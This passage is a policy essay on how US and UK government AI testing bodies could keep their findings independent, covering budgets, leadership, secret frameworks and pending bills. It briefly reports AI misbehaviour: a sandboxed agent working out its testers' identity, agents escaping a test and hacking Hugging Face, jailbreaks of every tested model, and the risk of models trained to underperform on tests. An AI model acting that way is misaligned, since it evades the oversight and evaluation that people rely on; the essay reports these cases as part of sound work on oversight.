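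Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Other critics feared that the White House might mute findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and openness to outside interests had weakened trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. But the industry is not united in wanting a weak centre, since OpenAI called in June for the government to strengthen it.

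Budd and Khanna both wanted the centre to publish more, though they would probably disagree about how far to regulate AI. Their agreement makes it harder for the White House to dismiss the complaint as partisan, but it doesn't show that Congress will act. Bills to give the centre a legal basis were still pending.

### A framework the public cannot read

The rules for the new testing system are also secret. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Cairncross's office later declined in writing to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

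Some of the framework may need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the exact tasks in the NSA's test could train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid being labelled a covered frontier model. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still explain who runs the tests, how long they take, who sees the results and how a company can challenge them. The five senators had asked for much of this in August and suggested putting anything sensitive in a classified annex.

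Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that few people would object to the order's individual security measures, but was concerned about transparency and accountability. The framework's secrecy strengthens that concern, because rules for withholding results reassure outsiders only if they can read them. Reuters described the centre as having a role in the framework, and Transformer had earlier relayed a report that the role would be "crucial". Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the centre will run the tests or attend meetings about them.

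### Has closeness brought influence?

There is little sign so far that closer White House control has strengthened the centre. If co-management began in April, the centre already had two bosses in the White House when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, yet it still had only a marginal role. In November its annual allocation was still $10 million and it had no permanent director. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable did not credit the centre with finding any vulnerabilities, though this is weak evidence because the centre often reports to developers in confidence.

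The plan to move three senior officials is too recent to judge, and its effects will depend largely on who they are. If they are the centre's best scientists, the president's advisers will get expert answers quickly, but the staff who run the tests will lose their leaders. If they are managers, the scientists may end up further from the decisions, with another layer of officials summarising their work.

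A larger request for the centre in the president's next budget would be better evidence that the centre had gained influence, because it would cost money. So would a permanent director who took part in the first discussion of a dangerous model instead of the technical meeting afterwards. More meetings at the White House would not show that the centre had gained influence.

The most convincing evidence that the centre's tests matter would be a finding that changed the White House's mind. For example, officials might want to suspend a model because of a jailbreak, then drop the plan after the centre reports that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. If the centre's results only ever support what officials have already decided, officials may be using the centre to justify their decisions rather than to advise on them. Members of Congress with security clearance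 could check this without publishing anything sensitive, by comparing the dates and conclusions of the centre's reports with the dates of the decisions.

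## Britain's AI Security Institute, close to ministers and still publishing

UK AISI is at least as close to the prime minister as the US centre is to the White House, yet its staff have kept publishing. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him and his ministers. The institute has since published a test of a Chinese model and a letter warning Burnham that AI may outrun human control. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that it issued technical guidance in October on gaps in the testing of frontier models.

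### Legal position, money and staff

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the institute in November 2023. No statute ties it to a department, so Burnham could transfer it by his own decision. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out the transfer on 22 July. Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She warned that reorganisations take money and staff time, and that the new AI minister's responsibilities would be split between two departments.

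The institute has nonetheless been fairly durable. It has survived a change of name, a move to another department and a change of government. Its website still listed it under the old department months after the move.

Two published comparisons with the US centre imply that the institute has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the AP report carried by ABC News put the centre's at about one-eighth of the institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer counted about $15 million for the centre, including part of a loan, and AP counted only its annual allocation of $10 million.

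The government's recent figures are much larger, but they cover much more than the institute. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the security of public services such as schools and hospitals. That came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grant funding.

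Transformer also reported that the institute has more than three times the US centre's staff. It pays less than private companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited it with bringing first-rate technical people into government. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that such people will want some influence over policy in return for lower pay, and the institute can offer that.

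### Links to ministers and intelligence agencies

For about a year, the institute's chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Jade Leung took on the second job in August 2025 and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute, and for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across Britain. She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security.

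This arrangement let Leung give the prime minister bad news without an appointee rewriting it. But she was also promoting AI investment while helping to lead a body whose results might discourage it. There is no public sign that she softened a result, but sceptics would have had less reason to wonder whether she did if different people had held the two jobs.

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In its advertisement for a director, the institute had come close to asking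 for both neutral and responsive competence in one person, seeking someone to turn "technical insight into proportionate government action" and to lead its work with the national security community.

The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and with defence scientists who help it assess whether AI could assist dangerous research. It still published tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K3 while Beaumont was in charge, even though intelligence officials are used to secrecy and their influence might have led it to publish less.

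### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, ministers and scientists both wanted to know how well it could attack computers. The AI Security Institute tested the model and reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text. It also reported significant improvement on simulations of longer, multi-step attacks.

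Ministers soon used the result in an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber attacks. They cited the institute's finding that models such as Mythos were substantially better at attacking than any it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). techUK's summary left out the difference between the two kinds of test, but the warning still followed reasonably well from the evidence, since real attackers have to complete long chains of steps.

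Outsiders could not easily check the result, because Anthropic had not released the model for general use. The AI Security Institute also says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers cannot verify it.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Outsiders could check more of the institute's next major test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. They tested how well K3 could carry out cyber attacks and whether its safeguards would stop it from trying.

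One test was ExploitBench, the public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that the US centre had just used on GLM-5.2. Its 41 tasks are based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

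The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into the network. As in the GLM-5.2 report, the testers had switched off safeguards on the American models, so they did not measure how often the public versions would have refused. The result therefore does not show that American safeguards work better.

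The staff disclosed other limits. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. One success in ten therefore shows that K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has let it in, but it is little evidence of how K3 would do against a well-defended bank.

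GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21% in the US centre's own report six days earlier. The two bodies revised the joint assessment on 12 August, which may explain the difference. The difference is too small to affect the main comparison.

The assessment does not state who approved its release. White House officials had reportedly told the US centre to pause such reports, so the centre may have needed their permission. In Britain, a minister could presumably have stopped this assessment or the Mythos one, since no statute protects the institute's right to publish. Anthropic could have blocked the Mythos test by refusing access to the model. Moonshot had less power over the testers, who would soon be able to download K3.

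### Awkward results

Neither of these tests embarrassed the British government. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises its results across many models, was a little more awkward for a government that wants people to adopt AI, because staff had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included this finding but put more emphasis on progress. Between model generations, the time staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, which is real progress but still not long for a determined criminal.

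The institute has also published a failure of its own, which an office mainly concerned with looking competent could easily have kept quiet. Its staff put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. In April 2026 they reported that the agent had worked out the institute's name, reconstructed a timeline of some of its research and inferred the identity of a human operator.

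### Do scientists and developers believe it?

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use the institute's free testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This shows that they trust the institute's engineering, but it is weaker evidence that they trust its findings, since a laboratory can use Inspect and still disagree with the institute about a model.

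The journal *Science* published the institute's study of how conversational AI persuades people, so at least some of its research has passed peer review. Most model tests are needed too soon for journal review, and the review of a persuasion study doesn't show that a classified test of biological weapons knowledge is sound.

Developers' safety documents offer perhaps the best evidence. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed multiple vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered. The companies had commercial reasons to play down faults in their products, so their acceptance of these findings gives the findings some credibility. But the companies also benefit from looking careful, and they choose which findings to include.

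### When American models stopped arriving

The institute depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

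Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

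The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. The September models had been out for almost three weeks by then, so if the institute had not received them earlier, its tests came too late to influence their release.

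The institute lost access because a foreign government made a request to two companies. No British minister had interfered, and the institute's good relations with Burnham could not prevent the loss. Even a British law requiring access might be hard to enforce against an American company whose government wanted it to refuse.

Dependence on developers could also make staff less candid. Staff who need access to a company's next model have a reason not to embarrass it over the current one, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain. The vulnerabilities described in the safety documents suggest that staff do report faults to companies, but they don't show whether staff would publish a serious fault if the company objected.

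Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. They suggest it help build a British industry of AI testing firms and set requirements for the firms that government hires. This would make the institute useful even without access to the newest models, but would also give it an interest in those firms' success. The US centre already has a similar problem, since it must both measure American AI and promote American interests.

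### Subjects and Parliament

The institute concentrates on severe risks, giving as examples cyber attacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. It does not list unfair decisions about job applicants or unemployment. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, and the persuasion study shows that staff can still look beyond weapons and hacking. But someone who wants to know whether AI treats people fairly will learn little from even an accurate report on K3's attacks.

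In September 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee studying AI and the future of work complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when members would be away, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. This may have been poor administration during a change of directors, but it is also what one might expect from a body that gets its money and instructions from ministers. OTA, by contrast, had to satisfy legislators from both parties.

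The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more concerned about the institute's lack of legal powers. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July.

### The letter to Burnham

In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's two directors warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He chose to make the warning public. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors also wrote that there was "no reliable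 evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before a parliamentary committee. He read out its main conclusion, including the statement of uncertainty, and added his own view that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Lutnick had been less careful with the DeepSeek results, leaving the qualifications to his staff.

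The letter was a forecast, so nobody can check it by repeating a test. It also helped Burnham make the case for an international agreement on AI, which he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting. If the institute's staff later find a dangerous model whose developer followed those standards, they will have to criticise both their own work and the prime minister's policy.

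### Has anyone tested its independence?

Burnham and his ministers have mostly been able to use the institute's findings. The Mythos result supported their warning to businesses, and the letter supported Burnham's diplomacy. Like Wolf's Bureau of the Budget in the 1940s, the institute shows that expert staff can be candid and useful while a leader wants candid advice. It offers much less evidence about what would happen if the leader stopped wanting it, because the severe dispute in September was with the White House rather than with British ministers.

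A harder conflict could easily arise in its new department, because the Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. The government plans to extend two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems. Suppose the institute's staff discovered that an attacker could use an email to take over an AI agent that several departments had just started using. Ministers would have a good reason to keep the details secret while the departments fixed the fault. After that, their remaining reason for secrecy would be to avoid embarrassment, and no statute would oblige them to let the institute publish.

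## Laws and rules that could protect findings while leaders set priorities

No law in Britain or the United States requires the government to publish what its AI testers find. Dividing control of evaluations between leaders and staff could change that without letting the testers run AI policy. Leaders would choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers, while staff would control the method, the findings and their release.

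### Where the line is hard to draw

If a minister asks whether a model passes a particular benchmark, she has already chosen the test. She would give the staff more choice by asking what she needs to know, such as whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital's network. The staff would then choose the tests and publish how they had interpreted the question. The US centre's staff were able to interpret their narrow order on Chinese models broadly only because Lutnick didn't object.

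Leaders can also avoid bad news by never asking about it. A rule could reserve part of the testing time, perhaps a fifth, for subjects the staff choose. OTA's director was similarly free to begin studies after consulting the board. The body could also publish the questions it receives, so that legislators would notice if one were missing.

Staff can't have sole control over what is released, because they may underestimate how useful a result would be to an attacker. Someone with a wider view of security has to be able to withhold dangerous details. That power is less open to abuse if it covers only those details, if a named official has to give a written reason for using it, and if the withholding expires after a set time.

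### A statute naming the body and its tasks

The Commerce Secretary can currently reassign the US centre's work without asking Congress. A statute would prevent that. Transformer argued that a statute would also make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help the centre attract talent.

A president could still leave the director's post empty, ask Congress for no money, or have another agency run the important tests, as Trump did in June 2026 when he put the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in charge of hacking tests. OTA's founding law stayed in force for decades after the office lost its budget.

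If the law says that the body "may" publish its findings, whoever controls the body decides whether it does. Outsiders would have a duty to enforce if the law instead said that the body "shall" publish a verdict on every model it tests within 60 days of the model's launch. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they believed a statute entitled them to see. But a lawsuit can take years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

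### A fixed term for the director

If a director's term runs past an election, a new leader inherits a director chosen by someone else. Lewis found that federal programmes whose chiefs had fixed terms scored well. But a term protects a director only if the law also limits dismissal, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most such limits for the heads of executive agencies.

The case began in 2025, when Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Commission's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, a district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

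The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the Court held that if an agency exercises executive power, protecting its heads from dismissal without cause violates the separation of powers. HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's summary that "the President may remove his subordinates at will." The Court confirmed an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (DLA Piper, 2026).

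A lawyer could argue that an office that only tests models and reports the results exercises little executive power. The lawyer could also cite a 1988 decision in which the Court upheld limits on removing a lower official with narrow duties. Roberts's language makes both arguments risky to rely on, and neither would help much if the office could also license or block models.

Congress might instead require a president to give notice and reasons before dismissing the director. It already does this for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

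Another option is to make the body a congressional agency, like CBO, so that the president could not dismiss its director. Developers and intelligence agencies might then share less information with it.

The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the British government's official economic forecasts, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Parliament could give UK AISI's directors the same protection through an ordinary Act.

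### Career staff and Schedule Policy/Career

Career protection for staff matters for protecting findings because staff do more than the director to produce them. Going by Gailmard and Patty's model, it also gives staff a reason to learn skills that only the government needs.

In January 2025 Trump revived Schedule F under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rules in February 2026, and they took effect in March. They cover career posts that influence policy, about 50,000 by the agency's estimate. The rules forbid loyalty tests and require hiring on merit, but people in these posts lose the usual protections against dismissal. A tester in one of these posts who was fired over an unwelcome result could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears such cases. Trump's order of June 2026 moved the first group, close to 8,000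 workers, into the new schedule. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

A senior tester who measures how often attacks succeed has to decide which attacks count as realistic. An administration could use Gulick's argument about officials with discretion to reclassify her job as a policy position. Congress could prevent this by declaring that people who design tests and report findings do not hold policy positions.

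A leader can also bypass job protections for career staff without firing anyone. The first Trump administration moved the Economic Research Service to Kansas City, and in October 2026 the White House planned to take three senior officials from the US centre. An appointee placed above career staff can rewrite their summary.

### Registering tests in advance

To register a test, staff would publish a dated record before they begin, listing the model, the question, the tasks, the scoring rule and the day the result is due. This guards against people trying several methods and keeping the one that gives the most flattering result. A public register would have let outsiders confirm that the US centre chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance.

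The danger is larger than it may seem. In the earlier hospital example, half of all models were safe, and the test passed 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose an official has staff run five different tests of that quality on each model and publishes only the best result. If the tests make their mistakes independently, an unsafe model's chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

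A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one test. So although every published number would be true, a model with a published pass would have a 1 ÷ 1.67, or about 60%, chance of being safe, compared with 82% for a single honest test.

Publishing the tasks themselves would let developers train on them. Staff could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of tasks. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different code, so anyone could check that a file released later was the original. The same method would hide the name of an unreleased model until its launch.

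An official can still order informal trials and register only the test that gave the result they wanted. To limit this, a rule would have to require staff to log every run on the model, including abandoned ones, and bar ministers from citing results from unregistered tests. In an emergency, staff could register a test in the morning and run it in the afternoon.

### A release calendar, and what happened to the jobs figures

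The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Labor Department, has long published numbers that presidents dislike. It announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance and normally releases them at 8.30 on a Friday morning. A 1985 directive from the Office of Management and Budget requires advance schedules for the main economic indicators. The directive allows the president to see the figures shortly before publication, but it required other executive branch officials to wait an hour after release before commenting. A 2014 directive requires statistical agencies to be objective and free from political influence, and a 2024 regulation requires their parent departments to respect that independence.

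Under the calendar, nobody can choose when to publish. Because the public knows when the figure is due, a delay looks like concealment. The hour's wait lets people read the finding before they hear politicians' interpretations of it. Readers of the first DeepSeek press release didn't have that time, because Lutnick's view was near the top.

BLS builds its jobs estimate from a survey of more than 100,000 businesses and government agencies. Many reply late, so BLS revises each month's figure twice. Once a year it also corrects its estimates against tax records that cover nearly every job.

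On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers rigged, without giving evidence. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, and she had more than two years left in her four-year term. But the law sets that term "unless sooner removed", so it did not protect her even before *Slaughter*. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out that commissioners do not produce the estimates.

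The administration had a reasonable complaint about accuracy. The revisions were unusually large, and fewer businesses were answering the survey. That September, the preliminary annual correction lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000, which the White House treated as vindication. The final correction was a little under 900,000. These errors matter to anyone setting interest rates, but they are poor evidence of bias against Trump. BLS found them through its normal published procedure, which had also produced large downward corrections under Biden.

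The dismissal does not seem to have compromised the figures. McEntarfer's deputy, career official William Wiatrowski, took over, and the next report came out on schedule on 5 September. It was worse news for Trump, with 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss in June. Trump's first choice for commissioner, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination after a few weeks, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist.

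A lack of money disrupted the release schedule more than the dismissal did. During the government shutdown that autumn, BLS published the September report almost seven weeks late, and it never produced an October unemployment rate because nobody had carried out the household survey. The rule on early access also failed. In January 2026, the evening before a jobs report, Trump posted a chart based partly on the report's unpublished figures. The White House said the disclosure was inadvertent.

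The effect on trust is harder to measure. Surveys for the American Statistical Association found that the share of adults who trusted federal statistics fell from a little under 60% in June 2025 to a little over half in September. The dismissal came between the two surveys, but so did much public argument about the revisions. In principle, the dismissal should have made good news less believable than bad. A reader who thinks the new commissioner fears for his job will still accept a weak jobs figure, but will want other evidence for a strong one. Private payroll companies' estimates and state tax records can provide that evidence for jobs, but there may be no such evidence for an AI model that only its developer can run.

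AI models aren't released monthly, so an evaluation body would need a publication deadline counted from an event. The best event is probably the day the model goes on sale. If the deadline were counted from the end of testing, a leader could delay publication by keeping the test unfinished. The body could publish at a fixed hour, with ministers making no comment until the next day.

### Reviewers outside the government

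Outside reviewers can catch mistakes and testify that the staff didn't slant a result. Astin's reviewers in 1953 began work only after the dispute, but a standing panel with access to restricted results could respond in days.

A leader can close such a panel or replace its members. Early in 2025 the administration abolished the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, a group of outside economists who advised BLS and two other agencies, so it no longer existed when Trump called the jobs figures rigged. In June 2025 the health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines. A statute could make this harder by letting scientific societies nominate the members and by staggering their terms. The panel would also need its own right to publish, since the Secretary can withhold a report that goes only to him.

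Panel members can have loyalties of their own, because many people qualified to review an AI test have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or belong to groups that campaign on AI risk. Publishing these interests would help readers more than searching for reviewers who have none.

### A public summary beside a classified annex

Some evidence has to stay secret, so an evaluation body could write each report in two parts. A public summary would name the model and state the question, the verdict, the margin of error and any serious doubts. A secret annex would contain working attacks and intelligence, and would go to officials and cleared members of Congress. A hospital could act on the summary without learning how to build the attacks.

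This keeps the verdict from being withheld along with the details. But the executive branch decides what is classified, so a leader could move the verdict into the annex or publish a summary too vague to use. The same staff should write both parts, and a reviewer with security clearance should confirm publicly that the two parts agree. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for developers to justify what they black out in their own safety reports, and a law could require the government to do the same.

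### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Five proposals in Congress would write some of this into law, but none had passed by early December. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

The most modest proposal is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June. Transformer reported that it would put the centre's current work into law and authorise $20 million for it, about twice its regular allocation. Members had wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The centre would stay in NIST while the government studied whether to move it elsewhere in Commerce and whether it needed more powers. The bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis but would not require anyone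 to listen to it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act was a much larger draft that they never introduced as a single bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, under a director appointed by the Secretary. The centre would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, could charge fees, and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. It would license private "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which put off most Democrats.

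Charging AI companies fees would make the centre less dependent on Congress's annual funding decisions, one of which ended OTA. But it would also give the centre a reason to please those companies, unless the law fixed the fees and made them compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act turned the draft's rules for frontier models into a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, to license the private verifiers, which would have to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding.

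One provision rewards verifiers for reporting problems candidly. A verifier can lose its licence if it approves a model that turns out to be too dangerous, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

These rules protect verifiers from the companies better than from the government. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence on the grounds that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, which would be easy to allege in such a fast-moving field. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the Under Secretary would decide.

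Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two newer proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

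Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues thought the act would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, published on 2 December by its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The centre could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. One sponsor, Don Beyer, was still asking experts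 for comments when the three published their outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Location | Who would test | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST, with a study of moving | The centre, by voluntary agreement | None |
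| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce, outside NIST | The centre and private verifiers | Fines and court orders for developers that break the rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator in Commerce | Government staff inside companies | Secretary can block release, and the centre can limit the growth of capabilities |

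Hashim and colleagues gave no budgets for the last three. Placing evaluators in every leading company would cost far more than the roughly $15 million the centre has for 2026.

The three later proposals would bring AI testing closer to CBO's position, as part of a process that can't easily go on without it. They would also give a president more reason to control the testers. When a test result can stop the sale of a product worth billions of dollars, companies will lobby the White House, and the Commerce Secretary, whose job includes promoting American business, will hear from them first.

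The effect of withholding a result also depends on the bill. Under MONITOR, a model without approval stays off the market, so officials can put pressure on a developer by withholding a favourable result. The SAFE draft seems to allow a model onto the market unless the government acts to block it, in which case withholding a bad result would help the developer. A deadline for the verdict would reduce both risks.

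Sending copies of reports to the states may protect findings better than anything else in these proposals. Under the Great American AI Act draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive every verifier's report. Trahan's office described their role in enforcement as a way to keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure". A president could still withhold a report from the public, but not from an attorney general of the other party who had chosen to receive it.

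Some outside auditing may begin without Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in 2026, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A later president could drop that requirement just as easily.

### The democratic objection

Voters can remove a president, but they cannot remove a tester. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*, holding that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, according to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*. An insulated staff could pursue its own agenda without falsifying anything. Staff who fear an AI catastrophe may design harsher tests than the public would want, while those who hope to work for a developer may design gentler ones, and both groups could defend their choices as technical.

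The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave a value judgement to experts. It defines the acceptable level of catastrophic risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh, and verifiers would assess whether developers had achieved it. To do so, they would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of many deaths. No test can settle how much risk the faster research is worth, and verifiers have no better claim to decide than anyone else. The division between questions and answers suggests that verifiers should instead estimate the risk, and an elected official should decide whether it is acceptable.

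The usual reply to the objection is that leaders would keep control of priorities, since they would set the budget and most of the questions and could ignore the answers. This is partly right, but a tester who controls the method still has some influence over what the public comes to fear. That influence matters more when the choice of method is less technical. Deciding which political narratives are misleading is much less technical than counting successful hijackings, so a leader has a stronger claim to a say in that test, preferably by approving published criteria before anyone runs it.

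The insulation rules would also restrain the staff. If a calendar fixes the publication date, a tester who dislikes the president can't hold back good news until after an election. She also can't hunt for an alarming result if she has to register the test and log every run. Outside reviewers can find her bias as well as the president's. The law could also require staff to answer the leader's questions on time and forbid them to recommend policies, which is how CBO's economists already work.

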